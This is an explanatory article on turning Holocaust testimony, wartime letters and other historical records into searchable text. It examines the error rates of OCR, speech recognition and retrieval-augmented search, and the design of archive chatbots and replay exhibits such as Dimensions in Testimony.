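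## Turning recordings and papers into searchable text

Even if the archive gets every permission it needs for the 1995 interview, a search program can't use the video, because the program compares text. The archive also holds a letter that the woman's mother wrote in Yiddish, in pencil, in 1942, but so far it exists only on paper.

Recorded interviews and letters go through much the same steps. Staff digitize the tape or photograph the letter, and software turns the sound or image into words. A person or a model writes a description with names, dates and a summary, and may also translate the text. Software then divides the text into passages, attaches metadata to each one and adds them to the index. Someone should also check the text against the original, although archives differ on whether this must happen before readers can search it. Each step can introduce errors, and most readers will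 see only the text.

### Reading the letter

Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts images of writing into text. Researchers calculate its character error rate by counting the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the output, then dividing by the number of characters in the correct text. They calculate the word error rate the same way, using words instead of characters. It is usually much higher, because one wrong character makes the whole word count as an error.

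OCR programs make errors even on printed text. In *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026), Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues tested OCR programs on 94 snippets of old Swiss newspapers that they had also transcribed by hand. Tesseract, a widely used open-source program, had a character error rate of 9.3% and a word error rate of 25.9%. Google's commercial service had rates of 2.9% and 12.5%.

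Handwriting is harder, and the mother's letter is in a script for which there has been little software. Sergii Gurbych of Vilnius University has developed a model for handwritten Yiddish that is about 95% accurate, according to JNS, a Jewish news agency. If that figure refers to characters and the errors are spread evenly, a six-letter word has a 74% chance (0.95⁶) of being right, and about 80 words in a passage of 300 such words would be wrong. Real errors tend to cluster in faint or damaged places, which leaves more of the other words intact. Gurbych says that people still need to correct the output by hand. A reader who doesn't know Yiddish can't tell when an online translator has turned a misread word into a sensible sentence, although Vilnius University suggests in its announcement that anyone can paste the recognised text into one and no longer needs to know the language.

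Older OCR programs make errors that people can see. In one Swiss notice, Tesseract turned *viande* (meat) into "viamde". Language models are more likely to produce a real word that fits. The newsletter Humane Ingenuity printed a model's working notes on a nineteenth-century letter from Cork, which list "exercise" and "every day" as possible readings of a faint word. The model chose "occasionally", partly from the context, and that may well be right. But if the faint word in a mother's letter is the surname of the family hiding her daughter, the context can't show which name is correct, and the transcription should have a marked gap there.

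Archives can also use a language model to correct OCR output. The best model that Konstantinidis and colleagues tried reduced the errors in text from Google's OCR program to 1.5% of characters and 4.9% of words. But a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, raised the character error rate in text from Apple's program from 3.7% to 4.8% because it added words of its own.

### What the last letters lose

A perfect transcription can still leave out part of what a document means. Yael Hacohen of Tel Aviv University examined this in a 2026 article in *AI & Society*. Hacohen put images of three objects from the Holocaust through the usual steps: cleaning the image, recognising the handwriting with the program Transkribus, correcting errors, translating and cataloguing. The language model Claude translated the text and wrote the catalogue descriptions. *Использование ИИ может привести к потерям при архивировании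 свидетельств жертв Холокоста* (2026), on the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, describes all three objects.

The first is Eva Schulzová's illustrated poem about a night in the Terezín ghetto. The Germans deported her there when she was ten and later murdered her at Auschwitz. The poem ends with the question of how many more such nights there will be. Transkribus read the pale pencil of the last lines poorly, and its errors clustered on the words that connect the poem with Terezín. Even an accurate transcription separated the verses from the drawings.

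The writer Eliezer Heiman scratched the names of his family into two clay tablets in September 1943, while the Germans were destroying the Kovno ghetto in Lithuania. The software could not distinguish the letters from cracks, shadows and soot. The soot is only an obstacle to a transcriber, but it comes from the fire that destroyed the hiding place. *האתגר של זיכרון השואה בעידן הבינה המלאכותית* (ישראלי, 2026), an article in the Israeli newspaper ynet, adds that the people hiding there died and that the tablets are shaped like those of the Ten Commandments. *特拉維夫大學研究示警：AI 數位化恐抹除大屠殺文物歷史脈絡* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same study, calls the maker of the tablets a survivor, so even a journalist's short summary can get this history wrong.

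The third object is a piece of cloth on which Sal Bramson, a 25-year-old from Amsterdam, drew his prison cell in January 1943 and labelled the drawings in Dutch. It was hidden in the collar of a shirt he sent out for washing and reached his mother that way. The labels alone give little idea that a son was showing his mother how he lived.

Hacohen chose these objects because they were difficult, so they are not a representative sample. A typed transport list would lose much less. A typist who copied out Bramson's captions would also leave out the collar unless somebody wrote it down, so the problem is not unique to AI. But a typist has at least held the cloth or seen a picture of it, whereas software can process thousands of items that no one on the staff has looked at.

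Hacohen recommends that archives keep each transcription linked to the original object, document every change made during processing, and mark doubtful readings. For the mother's letter, this means a photograph next to the text, brackets around uncertain words, and a note that she wrote the last two lines up the margin because she ran out of paper.

Descriptions and summaries need the same care. A researcher found that ChatGPT's summaries of recorded survivor testimony omitted harrowing details, according to Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*. If an archive indexes only the summaries, searches can't find the omitted details.

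### Transcribing the interview

Speech recognition software works best on ordinary words in one language, but the woman in the 1995 interview speaks English with an accent and uses Yiddish, Polish and German words for things she never learned to name in English. The software might turn *Appell*, the German word for a camp roll call, into "apple". Place names are harder still, because the same city can be Kovno, Kaunas or Kauen depending on who is speaking, and a village's name may hardly appear in the software's training data. Nanomi Arachchige's doctoral thesis on Holocaust testimonies, *Computational Analysis of Historical Narratives through Large Language Models* (2026), treats mixed languages and place names as problems in their own right. It also lists the lack of standardised, annotated test data as a gap in the field, which makes it hard for an archive to predict how well a program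 will work on its interviews.

A list of known people and places helps, as long as the software uses it to suggest spellings and doesn't overwrite its original transcription. Otherwise, it may replace a small village's name with a better-known town's. The archive can keep the spoken form in the transcript and put the standard name in a separate field.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's speech recognition program Whisper and found that about 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. These errors were more common when a recording had longer stretches without speech. Survivors often stop for a long time before the worst part of a story, and a sentence invented there would be hard to spot and would look like the witness's own words. The researchers used a 2023 version of Whisper, and newer programs may do better.

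More often the transcript omits the pause. It also leaves out tone and gesture. If the interviewer asks the woman whether the farmer treated her well and she answers "Oh, very well" with a bitter laugh, her answer reads as praise in the transcript. "He was this tall" means nothing without the video. Software can measure a twelve-second pause and note it in the transcript, but labelling the pause "grief" is an interpretation. A time code linking to that moment in the video is safer.

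### How much the errors affect search and answers

Konstantinidis and colleagues also measured whether cleaner text leads to better answers. They indexed 500,000 segments of Swiss newspapers from 1762 to 2001 and wrote 384 questions. Their complete system scored 87.1% on a standard measure of how well the search ranks relevant results, against 66.0% for keyword search, which they report as an improvement of 31.9%. Most of that came from better search methods, and correcting the text contributed much less:

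| Search on the ten top results | Ranking score, original OCR text | Ranking score, corrected text | Answer score, original OCR text | Answer score, corrected text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a second model that reorders the results | 84.9% | 87.1% | 63.6% | 65.9% |
| Without it | 74.4% | 69.7% | 61.4% | 62.6% |

Correction improved the full system by about two points but made the ranking worse when the second model was absent. The answer score combines similarity of meaning with factual agreement, which was judged by the same AI model that wrote the answers, so 65.9% does not mean that about two thirds of the answers were right. The researchers conclude that correction matters less when the only goal is to answer broad questions.

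That seems right for this collection, but the text was fairly good to begin with. The chosen OCR program got 12.3% of words wrong in the hand-transcribed snippets, and correction reduced this to 7.0%. In an archive of faint Yiddish letters, OCR would get far more words wrong before correction. *OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that none of the OCR systems it tested was good enough to build a high-quality collection for retrieval-augmented generation. Its benchmark distinguishes errors in the words from errors in the formatting, such as broken tables. The benchmark's documents are mostly modern, including textbooks, financial reports and manuals, so it doesn't give an error rate for wartime letters either.

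Averages also hide the errors that families care about most. An embedding of a 300-word passage about a deportation hardly changes if one surname is wrong, so a general question about deportations will still find it. But a grandson who searches for the surname may get nothing, and the system may then report that the archive has no record of his family.

### The Roosevelt library

The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library in North Dakota and Microsoft have used this whole process to prepare about 300,000 records from more than forty repositories, including the Library of Congress and Harvard (Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues, *The Living Library*, 2026). A language model transcribes letters and other texts, describes photographs, and adds descriptive metadata. The system stores this new metadata separately from the metadata that came with each record, such as the name of the original collection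 and the rights. Neither the model nor the library's archivists can overwrite the original metadata in the system.

This separation lets a reader see which statements came from the archive and which from a model. It also preserves earlier cataloguers' mistakes and prejudices, so an archive that copies the design needs a third place for its own corrections to the inherited description.

To choose a model, the team compared the output of five with existing transcriptions of Roosevelt's papers at the Library of Congress. They selected OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had a character error rate of 13.0% and a word error rate of 9.9%. GPT-5 was slightly more accurate, but GPT-4.1 offered a better balance of quality, cost and speed. Oddly, the character rate is the higher of the two, perhaps because the two counts treated spacing or punctuation differently. Handwriting caused most of the errors with every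 model. Wang and colleagues consider the text ready for retrieval because its embeddings were very similar to those of the correct transcriptions. However, they did not test whether searches found the right letters, and similar embeddings are weak evidence that the names are right.

Archivists correct the results in a program called the Archivist App. They can filter records by source, type, review status or the model's confidence, then open a transcription beside the page image and edit it. The app keeps the model's original version and records who changed what and when. An archivist can also withdraw a record from the index.

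The library adds records to the index as soon as the model has processed them, and archivists review and correct them afterwards. Campfire, the library's chat tool for researchers, uses this index. An exhibit in which an AI-generated Roosevelt talks to visitors uses only a subset that curators have reviewed. Wang and colleagues call the larger collection "verified" in one place, which is too strong because the index includes records nobody has checked.

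Still, there is a good case for publishing transcriptions before checking them. If checking a record took ten minutes, 300,000 records would take 50,000 hours, or roughly thirty years of work for one archivist. A researcher can do more with an imperfect transcription and a picture of the page than with a letter that stays unsearchable until the 2050s. Readers may also report errors in the records they use, so staff learn which ones matter most.

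The case is weaker for testimony. Roosevelt died in 1919, and a transcription error in one of his letters will seldom hurt anyone alive. If software gets the neighbour's name wrong in the 1995 interview, the archive may accuse an innocent family of informing. Withdrawing the record later will not remove the accusation from a chatbot's answer that somebody has already copied. An archive should hold back such interviews until a person has checked at least the names and accusations.

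Between these two cases, an archive can use unreviewed text for search but not let a model answer from it. A search for Kovno would bring up the mother's letter, and the reader would see the photograph with a warning that a machine made the transcription. The model could quote the letter only after review. This is less convenient than a chatbot that answers from the letter right away, but the reader can check the original.

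Reviewers also need to check a random sample, because a fluent mistake may have a high confidence score. If they check 100 random records and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the sample size). In a collection of 300,000 records, that would be about 9,000 records with serious errors.

### Cutting an interview into passages

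A correct transcript can become misleading when software divides it, because a mistake and its correction may end up in different passages. Suppose a woman says in an interview, "It was Marek from next door who went to the police." She describes the house for two minutes, then says, "No, Marek had already gone. It was his brother." At 120 words a minute, the correction comes 240 words after the mistake.

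If passages are 300 words long, a passage contains both sentences only when it begins no more than 60 words before the first one. Developers often make passages overlap so that fewer sentences lose their context, but a small overlap hardly helps here:

- no overlap, with a new passage every 300 words: 60 ÷ 300 = 20% chance that one passage contains both
- an overlap of 50 words, with a new passage every 250 words: 60 ÷ 250 = 24%

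To guarantee that the two stay together, the software would have to start a new passage every 60 words, which would make the index five times as large. Even this fails if she corrects herself an hour later.

The same cut can make hearsay look like an eyewitness account. The woman might say, "I was in the cellar. My sister told me what happened in the yard," then describe how the police shot eleven people against the wall. If a new passage begins at the shooting, it doesn't show that she heard this from her sister. A model could then write that a survivor saw the police shoot eleven people, and link to the right interview at almost the right minute. Pronouns cause a similar problem. "He gave them the key" is useless or misleading if the man's name is in the previous passage.

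Splitting a transcript at the interviewer's questions works better than splitting it after a fixed number of words, because an answer usually stays on one subject. Long answers still need to be divided, and each part should include the question. The system can also give the model the passages before and after the one it found. When a later passage corrects an earlier one, someone has to go through the whole interview to link the two. A language model can suggest the links, but a person should check any that change who did what. The link has to go in the earlier passage's metadata, because a search for Marek will find that passage.

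### What each passage needs

The table lists the minimum metadata for a passage, using the interview and the mother's letter as examples.

| Field | Passage from the interview | Passage from the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and link to the original | Interview number, link to the video | Folder and item number, link to the photograph |
| Exact location | Time code, 41:10 to 43:05 | Page 2, with the position of the lines on the page |
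| Speaker or writer | The survivor, with the interviewer's question | The mother, writing to her sister |
| Date and place of the account | 1995, Chicago | 1942, written in the ghetto |
| Date and place of the events | Autumn 1943, her village | The same month, the ghetto |
| Language | English with some Yiddish; not a translation | Yiddish; machine translation into English |
| How the witness knew | Heard it from her sister | Saw it herself, except for one rumour |
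| Corrections and context | Corrected at 43:20; links to the passages before and after | The last two lines are in the margin |
| Who or what made the text | Speech recognition program and version; an archivist checked the names | Handwriting model and version; nobody has checked it |
| Doubtful readings | Village name uncertain | One surname illegible |
| Permission and warnings | Do not show the neighbour's name | No restrictions |

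Some of these fields are easy to fill in. Software already has the time code and the name of the program that made the transcript, and Konstantinidis and colleagues stored the date, page number and exact position on the page for each of their newspaper segments. Recording how the witness knew what she described takes much more work, because it requires attention to the whole account and the answer can change from one sentence to the next. If nobody has done that work, the field should contain "not yet assessed", because a model is likely to treat everything she describes as something she saw if the field is blank.

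## Searching a historical collection

After an archive has indexed the mother's letter and the 1995 interview, search software still has to find them. A large collection may contain hundreds of thousands of passages, but the model that writes the answer often receives only five or ten. A letter that the search misses has no effect on the answer.

Search programs rank passages by how well they match the question. This causes trouble with historical collections because people ask questions in today's language, while the sources use the language of their own time.

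### Keywords, embeddings and reranking

Keyword search looks for the words in the question. BM25, the usual method, scores a passage higher the more often those words occur in it, and gives rare words more weight than common ones. It works well for surnames, ship names and file numbers. It fails when the source uses a different word for the same thing, or when OCR misread the word.

Embedding search compares meanings, so a question about losing work to machines can find a passage about dismissed typists even if the two share no words. It is less reliable for finding surnames.

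Many systems run both searches and merge the results. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *A Preliminary Study of RAG for Taiwanese Historical Archives*, do this with a common formula called reciprocal rank fusion, which uses only a passage's position in each list. Each list gives the passage 1 ÷ (60 + position), and the program adds the results:

- third by keywords and tenth by embeddings: 1/63 + 1/70 = 0.030
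- first by keywords and missing from the embedding list: 1/61 = 0.016

The formula favours passages that both methods find. That is sensible for most questions, but sometimes only one method can find the passage a historian needs.

Reranking adds a slower model, which reads the question together with each of the best hundred or so candidates and reorders them. It can distinguish between a family that hid a child and a family that reported one to the police, although the two passages may have similar embeddings. It can't recover a passage the earlier search missed.

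None of these methods measures how good the evidence is. A 1975 magazine article that looks back on early fears of computers will closely match a modern question about those fears. A 1956 article that quotes frightened workers is better evidence, but it may not contain the word "computer".

### Thirty years of Der Spiegel

Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann (2026) measured this problem in *HistoRAG*, using 102,189 articles published between 1950 and 1979 in *Der Spiegel*, West Germany's leading news weekly. They chose computers as their subject because the vocabulary changed so quickly. In the 1950s the magazine wrote about the "Elektronenhirn" (electronic brain). By the late 1960s the usual word was "Computer", and in the 1970s writers also used "EDV" (electronic data processing).

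The researchers made a list of typical terms for each decade, ran an embedding search with each list and looked at the top 50 passages. With the 1950s terms, 48% of the passages came from the 1950s. With the 1970s terms, 72% came from the 1970s and none from the 1950s, although a random selection of 50 would have included about twelve from the 1950s. Part of this is reasonable, since "Minicomputer" was one of the 1970s terms and minicomputers didn't exist in 1955. But someone who asks today how West Germans first reacted to computers will use the later words, and may get nothing from the years when the reaction began.

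With all three lists combined, the 1950s supplied 28.4% of the results, slightly more than their share of the corpus. But the years 1950 to 1954 supplied only 4.2% of the results, though they make up 10.9% of the corpus, while 1965 to 1969 were heavily over-represented. If this search also returned about 50 passages, the early 1950s were short by only three or so, so the shortfall is much weaker evidence than the complete absence in the earlier test. Still, it shows that a check by decade can miss an imbalance within the decade.

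Searches can also miss relevant passages when a magazine covered a subject heavily in some years. Many similar passages from those years fill the top of the results and push out relevant ones from years with less coverage. This happens even if the searcher knows every old term for the subject.

### A quota for each period

Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann's remedy is to search each period separately and take the same number of passages from each. With six periods of five years and twenty passages per period, the system returns 6 × 20 = 120 passages. If an ordinary search for 120 passages kept the proportions of the combined query, the difference would be:

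| Period | Ordinary search | With the quota |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1954 | 4.2% of 120 = 5 | 20 |
| 1965–1969 | 29.2% of 120 = 35 | 20 |

The quota's drawback is weaker matches. In the researchers' comparison, the articles it added had an average similarity of 0.703, against 0.753 for those it replaced. That gap is larger than it looks because similarity scores tend to bunch together. In another of their tests, 120 passages all scored between 0.733 and 0.808.

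Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann accept some weak results because a historian loses more by missing a relevant source than by reading a marginal one. This is right for a researcher who will look through all 120 passages. But when a chatbot sends the passages straight to a model, no researcher reviews them first, so the weak ones may end up in the answer.

A quota also hides how much attention a subject received. If the system supplies twenty passages from every period, the model's answer could suggest steady interest in computers, even though there was very little in 1951. The system should therefore also give the model a rough count of the articles on the subject in each period.

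Within each period, the program still ranks passages by their similarity to the question, so adding older words to the question helps. The researchers trained a small model on the magazine's text to suggest related terms. For "Computer" it suggests "Elektronenhirne", a word that occurs only 16 times in the corpus and that few people would think of today.

### Judging relevance by written criteria

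HistoRAG then has a language model read each passage and score it from 1 to 10 against criteria the historian has written. For a question about hopes and fears about automation, the criteria gave the highest scores to passages that discussed those feelings explicitly, contained the voices of people affected, or showed public debate. The model must give its reasons, with evidence from the text, before the score.

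The researchers tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 120 passages from readers' letters. The correlation between the similarity scores and the model's scores was only 0.275, where 1 would mean that both ranked the passages in the same order and 0 that they were unrelated. A 1956 text, "Rationalisierer raus" ("Out with the rationalisers"), described workers' fear that automatic operation would displace older employees. Its similarity score was in the bottom quarter, but the model gave it 9 out of 10. A 1953 text with above-average similarity got 6 because it discussed technical progress only in general terms.

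The true correlation is probably somewhat stronger than 0.275, because neither score varied much. The search had already selected passages for similarity, and 87.5% of them scored 8 or more. A low correlation doesn't prove that the model's judgement is the better of the two. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann treat that judgement as an opinion that a historian can read and reject, so the model's written reasons matter more than its score.

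The score also depends on the model. Four models ranked 30 letters in nearly the same order, but Mistral's never scored a letter below 5, even when it described the letter as irrelevant. A rule such as "keep everything that scores at least 7" would therefore select different sources with different models, so keeping the top-ranked quarter is safer.

### Finding sources before interpreting them

HistoRAG separates finding passages from telling the model what to write, whereas ordinary retrieval-augmented generation uses one question for both. The historian first describes a topic, such as press coverage of automation and unemployment, then looks through the results and decides which to keep. After that, the historian asks the model how attitudes changed. The software sends nothing to the model until the historian tells it to.

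The researchers had several models write about 65 selected letters. The models consistently took "Rationalisierung" to mean automation or the unemployment it caused. For readers in the 1950s, the word also recalled the rationalisation movement of the Weimar Republic. The letters did not explain this, so better search of them could not have prevented the mistake, but a historian who knew the period could see what was missing.

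HistoRAG has been tested on only one magazine in one language, and mostly on readers' letters. Nobody has yet studied whether historians work better with it. A public chatbot could adopt the quotas and the written criteria without its users noticing, but most visitors to a museum's website won't sort through 120 passages before they get an answer. For them, an archive could have a historian select the sources for common questions in advance.

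### Words that hide a killing

The vocabulary of *Der Spiegel* changed without anyone planning it, but the SS chose some of its words to conceal murder. One was "Sonderbehandlung", literally "special treatment". *Der Begriff "Sonderbehandlung" im Sprachgebrauch der SS* (Auerbach, 1960) traces SS use of the word as a synonym for execution from 1939. PHDN's *"Special treatment" (Sonderbehandlung)*, a page on a French site that answers Holocaust deniers, quotes a German order on discipline in which the meaning is explicit: "Special treatment takes place by hanging."

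Most documents are less explicit. Holocaust Controversies' *Mass Killing Unit of Warthegau* (2017) quotes a letter of 3 May 1942 from Wilhelm Koppe, the SS and police leader in the Warthegau, a part of Poland that Germany had annexed. Koppe supported a request to send Poles with open tuberculosis to the Kommando Lange, the killing unit, for "Sonderbehandlung" ("special treatment"). A keyword search for "murder" will miss this letter. An embedding search may do worse and place it among hospital records, because special treatment for tuberculosis patients sounds medical.

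A search for "Sonderbehandlung" ("special treatment") will miss some records because the SS changed its euphemisms. In April 1943 Heinrich Himmler's staff told the SS statistician Richard Korherr to remove "special treatment of Jews" from his report on the "Final Solution". Their letter, reproduced in the Beate Klarsfeld Foundation's *The Holocaust and the Neo-Nazi Mythomania* (1978), supplied replacement wording about Jews transported to "the Russian East" who had "passed through" camps. The book also shows that Korherr missed one instance of the term, beside a total of 1,873,539 "evacuations". Jewish Virtual Library's *The "Final Solution"* lists two more terms that a search would need, the abbreviation "SB" and "Sonderunterbringung" (special lodging), which was used from about mid-1943.

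Specialists can compile a list of such terms, noting which offices used them and when, and the program can add the terms to a user's search. The list has to stay separate from the documents, because "Sonderbehandlung" is also an ordinary German word, and a program that replaced it with "killing" everywhere would add murders that never happened. Where a historian has established what a document means, a note should accompany the passage. Without one, a system could use Korherr's report to answer, falsely, that Jews "passed through" a camp on their way east. Those words replaced "special treatment" in the report, and the SS had murdered these people in the camps.

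### Changed names and other languages

German officials also renamed places. The village of Chełmno, where the SS ran a killing centre, appears in their records as Kulmhof, and the city of Łódź as Litzmannstadt. An embedding model has probably learned these two pairs because many texts mention them, but it is less likely to have learned the German, Yiddish and Polish names of a village with 300 inhabitants. A list of place names can supply them. The list should give each place its own identifier, because a larger town farther north is also called Chełmno, and a search for the name alone will mix the two.

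Searches can work well when the question and the records are in different languages, at least for well-studied languages. *Retrieval-augmented generation for natural language art provenance searches* (Henrickson, Atwell and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for searching German auction records in the Getty Provenance Index, a large database on the art market. A request in English for charcoal drawings by Max Liebermann found the German "Kohlezeichnung" in several forms, including one in the middle of a long description. Questions in Russian and Mandarin also worked. In the first trial, translated questions found every expected record, but the trial included only two such questions.

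In that trial, the prototype found 85.2% of the expected records for specific questions but 64.3% for vague ones. The second figure is approximate because the researchers had to use keyword searches to decide which records to expect. A later request for Venetian scenes that were not paintings returned an oil painting on cardboard. Embeddings often represent the subject of a request much better than its exclusions, so filtering on the database's "object type" field is safer, provided the field is filled in.

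German auction catalogues are relatively easy to search in English because German is a major language and art terms have standard translations. Answering an English question about a Yiddish letter is harder, especially if the software misread some of it.

### What the Taiwanese archives gained from metadata

Lin and colleagues tested whether catalogue information helps a search program find the right passage. They used 56 questions written by history students and the gazette of the Taiwan Provincial Council, a collection of 228,135 documents from the mid to late twentieth century. Without this information, keyword search put 21% of the relevant passages in its top five results. When the researchers added it to each passage before indexing, the figure rose to 48%.

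The most useful fields were those that described the content, such as the title, abstract, category and keywords, rather than dates or the names of people and organisations. This is probably because the subject of a debate may never appear on a page from the middle of it. In one case, the share fell to 8% when the program used metadata only after the search, to reorder the passages it had found, because the reordering did not use the passages' own text. These percentages are rough because there were only 56 questions, but the gain is a good reason to pay cataloguers.

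The study's other collection was the diaries of Fort Zeelandia, the Dutch headquarters in Taiwan in the seventeenth century. The students wrote 173 questions about the diaries. For questions that needed several passages, no method put more than 28% of the relevant passages in its top five results.

The model also answered questions about time badly. The search found 43% of the relevant passages for these questions, but the answers contained an average of 1.3 correct facts, compared with 3.0 across all questions. That comparison exaggerates the problem, since a question about a date may need only one fact. But the answers also had more invented or irrelevant statements than average, so the model handled dates poorly even when it had useful passages.

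Even with better search, GPT-4o still made things up, sometimes when the search had retrieved exactly the right passages. In one answer about the council, it presented members' demands as measures the government had already carried out. GPT-4o is now an old model, but a historian would check any summary of a parliamentary debate for this mistake.

### TRACE and searching in several steps

A single search works poorly for a question that needs several sources, because the searcher may learn the crucial name only from the first source. *TRACE* (Bian, Puren and Cafiero, 2026) uses an agent, a language model that chooses what to search for next. The agent searches 3,386 French documents from 1887, which come from parliamentary debates and two Paris newspapers with opposing politics.

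A historian might ask how parliament and the newspapers treated the scandal over the sale of honours, which forced President Jules Grévy to resign that year. TRACE would work through the question as follows:

1. A model splits it into smaller questions, each about the debates or one of the newspapers.
2. Keyword and embedding searches, and a date search where the question has a date, supply the first passages.
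3. The agent accepts, rejects or holds each passage, and writes a short reason whenever it accepts one. It then searches again with what it has learned, such as a deputy's name.
4. When it has finished a smaller question, it reconsiders the passages on hold and writes a summary for the next one. The system can also change the remaining plan.
5. The final list puts documents first if the agent accepted them for several of the smaller questions.

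The agent returns a list of sources rather than a finished answer. For each source, a historian can see which smaller question led to it, which search found it and why the agent accepted it.

Bian and colleagues tested TRACE on 1,752 questions and measured the share of relevant documents in the first ten results:

| Type of question | Keyword search | Embedding search | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs one source | 77.4% | 87.9% | 89.3% |
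| Combines several sources | 59.6% | 66.5% | 88.9% |
| Links sources through a shared name | 62.3% | 66.5% | 75.0% |
| Compares viewpoints | 18.0% | 30.2% | 67.4% |
| All questions | 64.3% | 73.4% | 85.6% |

TRACE's agent adds almost nothing to a good embedding search when a question needs only one source. It is worth using for comparisons, where ordinary search fails badly. On those questions, an agent without TRACE's other steps found 46.6% of the relevant documents, and splitting up the question raised this to 62.5%. TRACE costs about two cents per question but needs nearly three minutes of model time, which is acceptable for a researcher but probably too long for a visitor using a museum screen.

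The test also shows why it helps to combine keywords and embeddings. In the first batch, 28.8% of the relevant documents could be found by one method but not the other.

The agent's judgement was as much of a problem as its search. Of the relevant documents missing from the top ten, it had found and rejected 36.8% and never found 36.5%. Historians should be able to inspect the rejected passages too, because the reasons given for accepted sources don't help them notice a wrongly rejected one. Bian and colleagues plan to let experts check the passages on hold before the agent discards them.

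Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann deliberately avoided agents. They argue that each time an agent chooses where to search or what to keep, it makes a decision that the historian can't see or dispute. TRACE partly addresses this objection, because historians can see many of those decisions afterwards in its record. But the agent makes about 34 calls to the model for each question, and few people will read that many steps. Although 24 researchers at six institutions have had access to TRACE since March 2026, nobody has measured whether the record makes their checking faster or better.

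All the documents in the test also come from a single year, so the test doesn't show whether the agent would search for "Elektronenhirn" when asked about computers. An archive that covers several decades could give the agent a quota for each period.

### An assistant for tracing looted art

When someone asks how many objects of a certain kind a museum database contains, the program has to check every record, so retrieving the five best-matching passages isn't enough. It is better to have a model translate the question into a database query and have ordinary software count the results.

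Three professors at Santa Clara University in California built the AI Provenance Assistant. Michigan Public's *An AI chatbot is joining the search for art* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, reports that the assistant searches only one database so far, on art that passed through the Jeu de Paume museum in Paris. The Nazis stored looted works in the museum and kept elaborate records there. The university says the assistant interprets a question and also searches for related terms, different spellings and translated names. It then writes an answer that shows why the records match.

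When asked which artworks belong to Hugo Simon, a Jewish banker and collector, the assistant lists more than 70, including works by Picasso and Canaletto. When asked how many pieces went to Nazi leaders, it gives 208, of which 81 went to Hitler. The list reflects ownership as recorded in the database and doesn't establish who has a legal right to the works today. The total of 208 depends on whom the software counts as a Nazi leader, so the answer should name the recipients it included.

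It is also unclear how much of the database the assistant covers. The university says the team copied data on an estimated 30,000 works, while Smithsonian magazine's *To Recover Artworks Looted by the Nazis, Researchers Are Getting Creative* puts the database at about 40,000. If both figures are right, a family could use the assistant to search for a painting that is in the database and get no result.

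The people who use the results have to check them. Prada (2026) points out in *Researchers Are Using AI to Help Find Art Looted by the Nazis* that experts still have to verify any restitution claim. Michael Santoro, one of the makers, told the Jewish News of Northern California that the records may be incomplete or flawed, "sometimes on purpose". Carla Shapreau, who teaches cultural property law at Berkeley, wants such tools to link to scans of the original confiscation and claim files, because the database's summaries can contain errors. "It's all speculative if you can't look at the evidence," she told NPR. The Getty prototype already links its results to the scanned auction catalogues.

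Marc Masurovsky of the Holocaust Art Restitution Project is more sceptical. He told NPR that people find looted art without AI, that many archives are not digitised, and that privacy laws restrict others. No search program can find a file that exists only on paper, but families also lose time searching records that are already online, because these are spread across many databases and languages. Shir Kochavi, a provenance researcher who gave feedback on the Getty prototype, warned that delays can postpone restitution to survivors and victims' families.

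Other tools search more widely. Legacy Explorer, from the Jewish Digital Cultural Recovery Project Foundation, covers a handful of databases, including the Jeu de Paume's, according to Michigan Public. The foundation's online exhibition, *Decoding the Records of Cultural Plunder*, presents the platform as a way to trace the owners as well as the objects.

The Santa Clara team also wants to find patterns common to looted works and search for them in collections where nobody has identified looted works. That could direct researchers to a painting with a gap in its history between 1931 and 1952, but many works have such gaps for innocent reasons. A match would be a reason to open the files, but a museum or family would still need documents to show what happened to the painting.

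## Writing the answer: replay, quote or generate

Once the search has found the right passages, the system has to turn them into an answer. It can play a recording of someone answering the question, quote a document or interview, paraphrase several sources with citations, or generate speech in a historical person's voice. The table lists these forms from most to least restricted. Each step down lets the system answer more questions but makes it easier for the answer to include something no source contains.

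| Form of answer | Questions it can cover | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Those to which someone recorded an answer | The software plays the answer to a different question | *Dimensions in Testimony* |
| Quotation | Those that a source addresses directly | The excerpt leaves out a correction or the context | Zekher's clips of the 1946 interviews |
| Paraphrase with citations | Those that need several sources | The new wording changes a claim or drops what mattered most | Campfire, the Roosevelt library's chat tool |
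| Speaking as the person | Almost anything, including events after the person's death | The model invents opinions and memories | Talk to TR, the same library's talking Roosevelt |

### Dimensions in Testimony

Museums used replay long before ChatGPT. At a late-1980s exhibit in the Nixon presidential library, visitors could pick one of more than 280 questions on a screen and watch a recording of Nixon answering it (Traum, Georgila and colleagues, 2015, *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Processing for Time-Offset Interaction*). *Dimensions in Testimony*, the USC Shoah Foundation's project with filmed Holocaust survivors, lets visitors ask questions in their own words.

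The first survivor to take part was Pinchas Gutter, who had been in the Warsaw ghetto and several camps. After a first round of filming, the team had about 1,400 clips. Operators chose clips by hand to answer test visitors' questions, and found that Gutter had answered less than 70% of them. The team used the gaps to plan a second round. With a little over 1,700 clips, the share rose to about 95%.

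In the finished system, software chooses the clip:

1. A speech recognition program turns the visitor's question into text.
2. A second program predicts which words a good answer would contain, and ranks the clips by how closely they match. It learned this from nearly 7,000 questions that people had linked to suitable answers.
3. If the best clip scores above a threshold, the system plays it. If that clip played within the last four turns, the system prefers another one above the threshold.
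4. If no clip reaches the threshold, the system plays a recorded non-answer.

A low threshold produces more wrong clips, and a high one makes the system decline questions that Gutter did answer. Traum, Jones and colleagues (2015) explain in *New Dimensions in Testimony* that a non-answer is usually better than a wrong clip.

In a test with 400 questions, the system found an appropriate direct answer for 60% to 66% and played an inappropriate clip for 10% to 16%. The rest got indirect or off-topic responses. The test included only questions for which a suitable clip existed, so it doesn't show how often the system declines when it should. If 95% of visitors' questions have a suitable clip and the system finds it about 63% of the time, roughly 60% of all questions would get a direct answer.

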